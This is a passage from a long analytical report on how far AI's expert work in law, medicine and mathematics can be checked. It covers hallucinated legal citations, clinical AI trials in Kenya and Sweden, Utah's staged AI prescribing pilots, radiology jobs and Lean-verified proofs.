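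An AI's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its answers need checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers to 31.7% of them, Perplexity to 15.0% and ChatGPT to 6.7%. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. It often applied rules that the legislature had since changed.

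Students in the study also rated how carefully they checked AI output. The average was 4.2 out of 5 among those who had come across invented citations several times, and 2.8 among those who never had. This was a survey, so it doesn't prove that bad experiences made the students more careful. If they did, people will check less as AI improves, and may miss more of the errors that remain.

### Clients cannot grade human lawyers either

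Clients already rely on professionals whose work they can't evaluate. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1963 that medical care differs from most goods because patients know much less than doctors and can't be sure what a treatment will achieve. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni described "credence" qualities, which buyers can't judge even after the purchase. For example, a driver whose car runs again may never learn whether the part needed replacing.

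*Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) applies Arrow's argument to law. It suggests that licences, professional schools and a duty to put clients first developed partly because clients cannot judge the service. If people accept this arrangement for human lawyers, it seems unreasonable to demand that they verify every piece of AI advice.

Licences, lawsuits and reputation are imperfect substitutes for checking the work, even when the expert is a person. A licence shows that a lawyer once passed an exam, but it doesn't show that their current advice is good. A client can sue over bad advice, but has to discover that it was bad and usually needs another lawyer to prove it. Reputation depends on results, which are partly luck. The Los Angeles court also granted all 92 requests that Worledge and colleagues sampled, although six had defects that should have ruled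 out a judgment.

Koenecke and colleagues think AI can't easily replace any of these safeguards. For instance, an exam is less informative about an AI system than about a person. A person who passes the bar exam can usually also keep track of a deadline or notice that a client is confused, but an AI might do very well on the exam and lack those abilities.

However, AI may not need its own licence if a licensed lawyer takes responsibility for its work. The client then relies on the lawyer, as before, and the lawyer has to decide how much to check. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to sell insurance against AI errors. An insurer would need to know how often errors occur, and claims would reveal only the errors that somebody discovered.

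One reason to be stricter with AI than with any one lawyer is that a widely used model could repeat a mistake in thousands of firms, while a lawyer who misunderstands a statute harms their own clients. But testing is also more worthwhile when many firms use the same model, because one large test could benefit them all.

### Which legal mistakes a lawyer can look up

A legal brief may contain several kinds of mistake, and the effort needed to find them varies widely. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches four kinds with the check that can catch each one. The table adds omissions, which Williams discusses, and unseen alternatives, the problem in the earlier settlement example.

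| Mistake | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | An automatic search of court records |
| A real case that a higher court has overturned | A citator, a database that tracks whether cases are still good law |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A relevant case or fact left out | Repeating the research |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |
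| A settlement for too little | Often nothing, since nobody sees the trial that didn't happen |

The first check is very cheap. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, lets anyone look up a citation for free. Software developers can check every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in its records.

Omissions are much harder to find, because nothing in the draft points to them. Williams argues that finding them requires redoing the work, so even careful review of the draft can't guarantee that it is complete. In the memo example, a lawyer might need one hour to check only the citations and quotations, but 4.5 hours to look for missing authorities.

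Williams may overstate the difficulty. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to point out a case that hurts the other side, and a second AI system can repeat the research cheaply. Catalini and colleagues warn that two AIs may miss the same things, but even an imperfect second search would find some omissions. Neither check would help much with private advice to a client about whether to settle, which no opponent reads.

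Current models still make the kinds of mistake that take more work to catch. Hicks reports that the legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs and found that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these mistakes can still look polished and cite only real cases.

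### Trials with law students

Randomized trials suggest that delegating legal work to AI and checking the result already saves time on many tasks. In the first trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 law students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. Some had access to GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it. GPT-4 made the students who used it 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. Quality improved only slightly and inconsistently.

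*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 trial by Schwarcz and others, used newer tools. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each completed two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent, a product that draws on legal sources. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140%, but mixed results for accuracy.

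Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota ran another trial, published in 2026, with about 100 students. Those who used AI to summarise a set of legal materials produced work that was 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the next task, a legal analysis that everyone completed without AI. The researchers think using AI had helped these students understand the law better.

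In the last task, all the students used AI to revise their own memos. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Students who had written a good analysis should have been well placed to reject bad changes, yet some evidently accepted them. Chance could explain some of this pattern, since an unusually good first score tends to be followed by a lower one. But if the effect is real, checking is hardest when the work is already good, because a change can make it worse without introducing an obvious error.

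Catalini and colleagues argue that people become expert checkers by doing routine work, so a firm that automates the work of junior lawyers may eventually run out of senior ones. The Minnesota students showed no loss of skill, but they used AI for only one task, not for the first five years of a career.

The participants in all three trials were students, who had no client to answer to and less experience than the lawyers who would normally sign the work. The trials also used older models. The time savings are better evidence about drafting and research than about the whole of a lawyer's job, since none of the tasks involved negotiating or finding out what a client wanted.

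### Invented citations in court

Invented citations are a useful test of the trust route because they are easy to check. If people used AI only where they could check its work, and then checked it, hardly any of these citations would reach a court.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October.

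New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider the problem major.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because some cases enter the database late. The figures for 2026 add up to 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

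Even a constant number of cases would suggest improvement, since people now use AI much more. Williams cites a study of 1,600 complaints filed in US federal courts. A detector flagged about 1% of the complaints from 2023 as containing AI-written text, and 18% of those from 2026.

Invented citations are rare compared with the number of lawsuits. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* used an earlier count to estimate one documented case for every 41,000 US lawsuits since 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the count includes only errors somebody caught. The estimate also doesn't measure how often AI makes errors, because many of those lawsuits involved no AI.

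The remaining errors may be getting harder to find. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). An automatic search for the cited case won't reveal either kind of error, because the case exists.

### Why people skip a cheap check

Many people who file invented citations don't know they need to check them. People without a lawyer may never have heard of a citation database, and Williams notes that a chatbot is often the only help they have. Lawyers don't have that excuse, particularly since the first well-known case was in 2023, when a New York judge punished two lawyers for filing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

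One explanation is that whoever decides whether to check suffers only part of the harm an error causes. Suppose a lawyer believes there is a 1% chance that a draft contains an invented case and expects a $3,000 fine if the court finds it. The expected fine is $30, less than a lawyer who bills $200 an hour charges for ten minutes' work. The damage to the lawyer's reputation may be much greater, but so may the harm to others. The opposing side has to investigate the citation, the judge loses time, and the client may lose the case.

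Firms have tried to solve the problem through policies and training, with limited success. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a case Williams discusses, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent checks. Frey describes an emergency motion by Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, that contained invented citations. The firm's own reviewers missed them, and opposing lawyers found them.

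Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a court filing did not exist. The correction he submitted removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. This took less effort than rereading the cases, but he could not have fixed the argument without rereading them. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

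Several people can also share responsibility for a filing without any of them checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on three lawyers who broke professional rules by submitting a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute, accepted responsibility, and the judge fined only the other two.

Courts or software companies could reduce the problem by checking every citation automatically, but that wouldn't make people read the cases. These failures also count against a simple version of the trust route, in which people avoid relying on work they haven't verified. Some lawyers and many other filers evidently used AI without checking even what they could have checked in seconds.

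### Who answers for the work

Professional rules make whoever signs a document responsible for it. Opinion 512 requires lawyers to understand what an AI tool can and cannot do, and to match their checking to the tool and the task. In March 2026, New York's court system adopted a model rule that individual judges can apply. It requires anyone who files a document, including people without lawyers, to review it carefully and independently make sure that it contains no invented cases or other invented material. Their signature certifies that they did this review.

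UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says lawyers also have a professional obligation to review their opponents' citations. When one side skips a check, it can therefore increase the other side's costs.

These rules allow lawyers to use AI, but they limit how much time it can save. A lawyer who has to review every filing cannot stop checking AI's work, however low the error rate falls. Williams points out that lawyers can still choose to check everything, check what they can and accept the remaining risk, or use AI only for the parts of the work they can verify. The rules don't specify how much review is enough, and Williams argues that nobody can know without better evidence on how often each tool fails at each task.

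Regulators can also approve a service that relies on AI from the start. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts. Its system does not propose case law, clients approve each step, and named solicitors remain responsible. The firm thus avoids the task most likely to produce invented citations and concentrates on repetitive claims, which suit checking by sampling. Utah is being similarly cautious with its AI prescribing pilots. We can't infer much from the approval of debt claims about when a regulator would let an AI advise on a merger.

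### What else keeps lawyers in the job

Lawyers have started using AI quickly. Williams reports that the share of legal professionals who use generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in 2025, and a later survey found that about 40% of organisations used it in 2026. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms in summer 2026 had used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. But lawyers mostly use AI as an assistant. They have been slower to delegate work to it, and the difficulty of checking that work is only one possible reason.

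AI may not be good enough yet. Harvey's results support this, as do the ratings by Mertens and colleagues, in which law had the lowest share of usable answers. If weak performance is the main obstacle, delegation should spread as models improve, even if lawyers check the work the same way.

Lack of trust is also a factor. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) draws on interviews with public defenders, who represent criminal defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. All of those interviewed insisted on human verification. Several would let AI review recorded evidence first but would still watch the recordings themselves, partly to catch things it had missed. For them, checking would take about as long as doing the work. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) describes a survey of 200 legal professionals. More than 80% reported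 broad access to AI tools, but less than a third felt very confident using them for legal work.

Clients may also want a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The public defenders valued spending time with clients and being present during a case. A frightened defendant may not accept an AI lawyer even if it has an excellent record, and a better grader would not change that.

Inertia seems to explain part of the early delay. In a 2024 survey in Illinois that Williams cites, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no use of AI. A year later, 74% reported using it. The two surveys may not have asked the same question, but better checking probably doesn't explain such a large change, because there were still no reliable error rates for legal tasks. Many law firms have also been slow to prepare. Nearly half of those surveyed had no AI policy, and most had given their staff no training.

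Protection of the profession is the hardest cause to separate from the difficulty of checking. A rule that only licensed lawyers may give legal advice protects clients who cannot judge the advice, but it also protects lawyers from competition. Regulators could help distinguish the two motives by stating what evidence would persuade them to relax the rule. If they still applied it to a service that had handled thousands of cases with fewer serious errors than lawyers make, client protection would be a weak justification.

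The evidence fits a combination of these causes better than any one of them. The time needed for checking probably matters most for work such as reviewing recordings or looking for missing authorities, where a proper check takes nearly as long as the task. It can't explain why firms were slow to write policies, or why some lawyers filed citations they could have looked up in seconds.

The number of lawyers is a poor measure of how much legal work has been automated. Low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a figure Williams cites, so lawyers could end up doing more work if it became cheaper. A legal aid lawyer who spends 1.4 hours on each memo instead of five could write more than three times as many without putting anyone out of work.

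## Medicine: trials, staged oversight and what they show

Medicine has unusually good ways to check expert work. Biopsies and later tests confirm many diagnoses, registries record which patients went on to develop cancer, and randomized trials show what would have happened without a treatment. Without these checks, medicine would probably be about as hard to automate as law or strategy, because doctors often disagree about difficult cases and it can take years to find out whether a treatment helped.

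### Cases with a known diagnosis

Medical cases are easiest to grade when doctors have already solved them, because a grader only has to compare the answer with the diagnosis in the case file. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 such cases, all difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the first paper on the system, describes how Microsoft turned each case into a simulated consultation. An AI system or a physician decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings.

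MAI-DxO organises existing language models into a panel that proposes diagnoses, debates them and weighs the value of each further test against its cost. This raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

The final results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%.

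The physicians' working conditions explain part of the gap. In the 2025 version of the study, 21 physicians got 20% of the cases right. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the researchers had restricted the physicians' access to textbooks and colleagues. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that in the final study physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and web searches. References therefore closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. The article also notes that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while hospitals would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. The study therefore provides little evidence of how MAI-DxO compares with such a team.

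Solved cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji points out that doctors normally have to diagnose patients from unstructured and incomplete information. In a published case, somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the findings.

The patients in the teaching cases are also seriously ill, which hides the problem of false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with a headache has a certain rare disease. A system that caught every case but also suspected the disease in 5% of the other patients would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. The benchmark partly guards against this by estimating what the tests cost. MAI-DxO's tests cost less than half as much as those ordered by ordinary language models.

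A study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center using real medical records also found that an AI model diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

Developers can train diagnostic AI on past cases with recorded diagnoses, which largely removes the problem of evaluating its answers during training. Some of those diagnoses will be wrong, since even pathologists disagree about borderline biopsies, but few other fields that rely heavily on judgment have such reliable answers to train on.

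The simulation's results are weaker evidence on the trust route, because a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

### Better records and unchanged outcomes in Kenya

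Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often have no senior doctor to consult. Penda gave some of them AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads their notes during a visit and flags possible mistakes.

The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), covered almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians rated the care in a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the AI tool.

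In this kind of grading, physicians judge a visit by what the clinician wrote, and the tool changes what clinicians write. A clinician who adds a missing detail after a warning will look more careful, even if the patient gets the same treatment. Hiding which clinicians had the tool would keep the physicians from favoring one group, but it wouldn't correct for the difference in the notes.

In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

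| Measure | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | Odds 74% higher |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | Odds 71% higher |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it; no significant difference |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 patients, against 17 without it; no significant difference |
| Patient satisfaction | No difference |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the true effect could be zero.

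The tool may have improved the notes more than the care, or too few treatments may have failed for the trial to detect a benefit. By the formula for comparing two advisers, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients in each group, and this trial had about 4,700. Its result makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

Deaths and hospitalizations would be more convincing outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. The researchers would have needed roughly 120,000 patients to detect a 25% reduction. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations that also required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

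Fourteen days may also be too short to reveal some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

The clinicians' behavior may also have limited the benefit. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought 72% of their decisions about the advice were unjustified. These clinicians often set aside advice that was probably right, whereas some lawyers trust AI output they should have checked.

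Penda could still reasonably keep the tool. The AI cost about four cents per patient, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, and the trial found no sign of harm. A clinic doesn't need proof of a large benefit to adopt a tool that cheap, as long as a clinician makes the final decision. Letting the AI treat patients alone would require much stronger evidence.

### A screening trial that took almost five years

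A missed breast cancer can take years to appear. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make some second readings unnecessary. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned half to AI-supported screening.

For those women, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

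In their first results, in 2023, the researchers reported that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and a later analysis found that they detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, since some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient.

The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported that result in January 2026, four years and nine months after the first women enrolled. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported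 mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

The rates amount to about 82 cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. Headlines described this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening was better than standard screening or acceptably close to it, and found that it was. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no increase in false alarms.

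By these figures, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate is itself a proxy for deaths, which would take many more years to count.

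MASAI would be useless for grading an AI system during training, because it produced only one comparison in almost five years. It is much more useful as evidence for permitting a system's use, but the system it tested is now several years old. The Kenyan trial has the same problem, since it tested GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models by the time the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

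A finished trial can make the next test faster, though. The researchers now know which of more than 100,000 women developed cancer within two years, so a new version of the software could score the same mammograms in days. This would test how well it recognises cancer, but not how radiologists would respond to its advice.

### Permission in stages

Utah has tried a quicker way to decide when AI may act. A state office can temporarily suspend particular rules for a company and observe the results. In January 2026 it let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In October it let Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne.

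Both agreements reduce a physician's involvement step by step. The table draws on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) and, for the acne pilot, on Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026).

| Physician's role | Renewals | New acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two physicians |
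| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

Both pilots are limited to low-risk work. Doctronic's AI can't change a treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Nolla's handles only mild to moderate acne, prescribes only treatments for the skin and refers severe cases to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

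In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the renewals pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The incidents reported by then carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

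### What staged review can miss

A reviewing physician can catch mistakes that are visible in the record, such as a wrong dose, a dangerous combination of drugs, or a photograph that shows a different skin disease. But if a patient forgets to mention that she is pregnant, which rules out some acne treatments, the physician reads the same incomplete questionnaire as the AI. A physician who reviews the record a week later also can't tell whether the treatment will work.

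The early stages are too small to reveal rare harms. By the 3/*n* rule, 500 patients without a serious adverse event show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 2,000, the chance of seeing no case among the first 500 would be 78%. Some harms will also go unrecorded because patients don't report them or don't connect them with the prescription.

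Sampling makes rare mistakes easier to miss. If the AI issues 5,000 prescriptions and five contain serious mistakes, a 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including any of the five. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but only with mistakes that cause noticeable symptoms.

Agreement with physicians is a convenient measure, but it assumes the physicians are right. If physicians were wrong in more than 5% of cases, an AI that never made a mistake would fail the 95% target. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 online urgent-care visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Expert reviewers thought the AI had done better in 36% of the cases where the two differed. Agreement can also be too easy to achieve, because a physician who sees the AI's proposed prescription first may approve it without thinking the case through.

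Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach to AI prescribing a "flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026). He and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but they want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors before it treats patients. Doctors have to pass exams and complete years of supervised training.

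One advantage of staged review over an exam is that it tests the AI on the patients it will actually treat. It is a reasonable way to start with acne, where most mistakes do little harm and a patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin. The same 500 cases would be much weaker grounds for letting AI prescribe chemotherapy, because one undetected error could be fatal. Utah has so far avoided this problem by choosing tasks where errors reviewers miss are unlikely to do much harm.

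### Why radiologists still have jobs

Radiology should have been among the first professions automated if difficulty in grading were the main obstacle, because scans are already digital and biopsies or later scans often show whether a reading was correct. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five to ten years.

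Ten years later, radiologists are doing well. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The US government expects their employment to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. US regulators have already cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

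People can evidently keep doing gradable work for a long time, so radiology gives little support to the claim that professions survive because their work is hard to evaluate. There are several other explanations for why the jobs remain.

One is that reading scans is only part of the work. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If reading took half their time and AI cut that half by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, it would free 22% of their working hours. A hospital with 28% more patients would then need as many radiologists as before. Demand is growing, because the population is ageing and doctors order more scans.

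AI can also create work. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) quotes a radiologist who compares current tools to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than an ordinary car. If a radiologist still has to read the whole scan and then consider the software's findings, the software may save no time. MASAI reduced the workload because, under its rules, many mammograms needed only one reader.

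Liability is another reason to keep a physician involved. If AI alone misses a tumor, the patient might sue the hospital, the software company or both. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes the legal scholar Michelle Mello, who says that courts haven't settled who is liable for AI's mistakes, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. When a radiologist signs the report, the question of who is liable is more familiar to the hospital.

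The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by its AI. Doctronic, which also has an agreement with Utah, says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

Payment rules can also discourage automation. If an insurer pays only for scans that a physician interprets, a hospital loses money by leaving the physician out, however accurate the AI is. Nolla avoids this by charging patients directly, starting at $4.99 a month.

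People in the field disagree about whether these rules are the main obstacle to replacing radiologists or whether AI still can't do enough of the work. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could already replace many radiologists with AI if they were ready to take on the "regulatory challenge". A radiologist replied that Katz had no understanding of the job, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*.

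Regulators already let some AI systems work alone. Understanding AI mentions IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and is allowed to do so without a physician reading the image. It looks for one disease, so researchers can compare its results with a clear standard. A radiologist reading a chest scan has to notice anything that might be wrong, including diseases nobody suspected. That broader task is much harder to test thoroughly. The difficulty of evaluation may therefore help explain why regulators approve narrow systems more readily than systems that would do the whole job.

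Employment figures can't show how much each of these causes matters, because growing demand for scans could hide much automation. The time radiologists spend per scan would be more informative. If that time fell sharply where the law allows AI to read scans alone and stayed the same elsewhere, the rules would be the likely obstacle. If it stayed the same everywhere, the software probably wouldn't be good enough yet.

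## Research: where gradable and judgment-heavy work sit side by side

Nobody needs a licence to prove a theorem or run a machine-learning experiment, and a wrong result rarely leads to a lawsuit. Several of the rules that may keep radiologists in their jobs therefore don't apply to research, which makes it easier to see what AI can and can't do. Researchers also do some work that is easy to check, such as proving a theorem or making a program run faster, and some that takes judgment, such as choosing what to study, designing a useful test and interpreting the results. If the difficulty of grading work slows its automation, AI should be noticeably worse at the work that takes judgment.

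### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI model states a claim in Lean and then writes a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step by fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, however persuasive it looks. The kernel needs no answer key, so it can grade an attempt at a problem that nobody has solved.

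This grader has four of Wei's five properties. It is objective and usually fast, it can run many checks at once, and it almost never passes a wrong proof. It lacks the fifth, a continuous reward, because it rejects a nearly correct proof just as it rejects nonsense.

AI's record in mathematics is what we would expect from the training route. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade, so the count doesn't support the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples.

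Some of these results have been cheap. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had solved ten problems whose main result had not advanced in at least a decade. According to Willison, OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

The number of failures matters less here than elsewhere. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems to solve ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, and Lean could have rejected the false proofs before anyone read them. A manufacturer with ten good plans for entering Brazil and 90 bad ones would have to work out which were good. Easy checking therefore helps people use AI as well as train it. It also removes most of the need to trust the model, since a mathematician can accept a proof once Lean has checked it.

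Mathematics has advantages besides being easy to grade, though, since it needs no laboratory and AI companies have deliberately worked on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, even though a program can score it. Epoch suggests that this may be because recent training had not focused on that kind of test, although it had too little early data to be sure. Developers' attention may therefore matter as well as ease of grading.

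### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can check that a proof establishes the claim as written, but not that the claim matches the question mathematicians wanted to answer. Suppose a problem asks whether every sufficiently large number has some property, and someone leaves out "sufficiently large" when writing it in Lean. A single small number without the property would then disprove the Lean version but leave the original question open.

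This is a practical difficulty for the problems left by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Erdős had stated some ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Lean also can't check whether a result is new. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but some had been solved years earlier and someone had only just found or confirmed the solution.

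A mathematician still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended question. That takes expertise, but it is usually much quicker than checking a long proof, because the statement may be a few lines and the proof hundreds of pages. Computer checking makes most of the grading easy and leaves a small part that needs judgment.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the question was worth asking. A computer could produce countless true statements about arithmetic with proofs that Lean would accept, but hardly any would interest a mathematician. The problems in djbinder's count were on the list because people had discussed them for years, so the count measures how well AI and mathematicians answer questions that people had already chosen, not how well AI chooses new ones.

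Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems selected partly for ease of grading. Each was unsolved when Epoch chose it, but has a program that can check a proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid with 668 rows of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. A question such as whether a field needs a new theory could not be included, because no program could check the answer.

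Good questions may become scarcer as AI answers the existing ones. A writer whom Willison quotes compares the stock of fruitful open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it renews. If that is right, more of a mathematician's value will come from proposing problems. Judging a new problem often takes years, because its importance depends on what others later build on it.

### METR's tests of checkable and open-ended work

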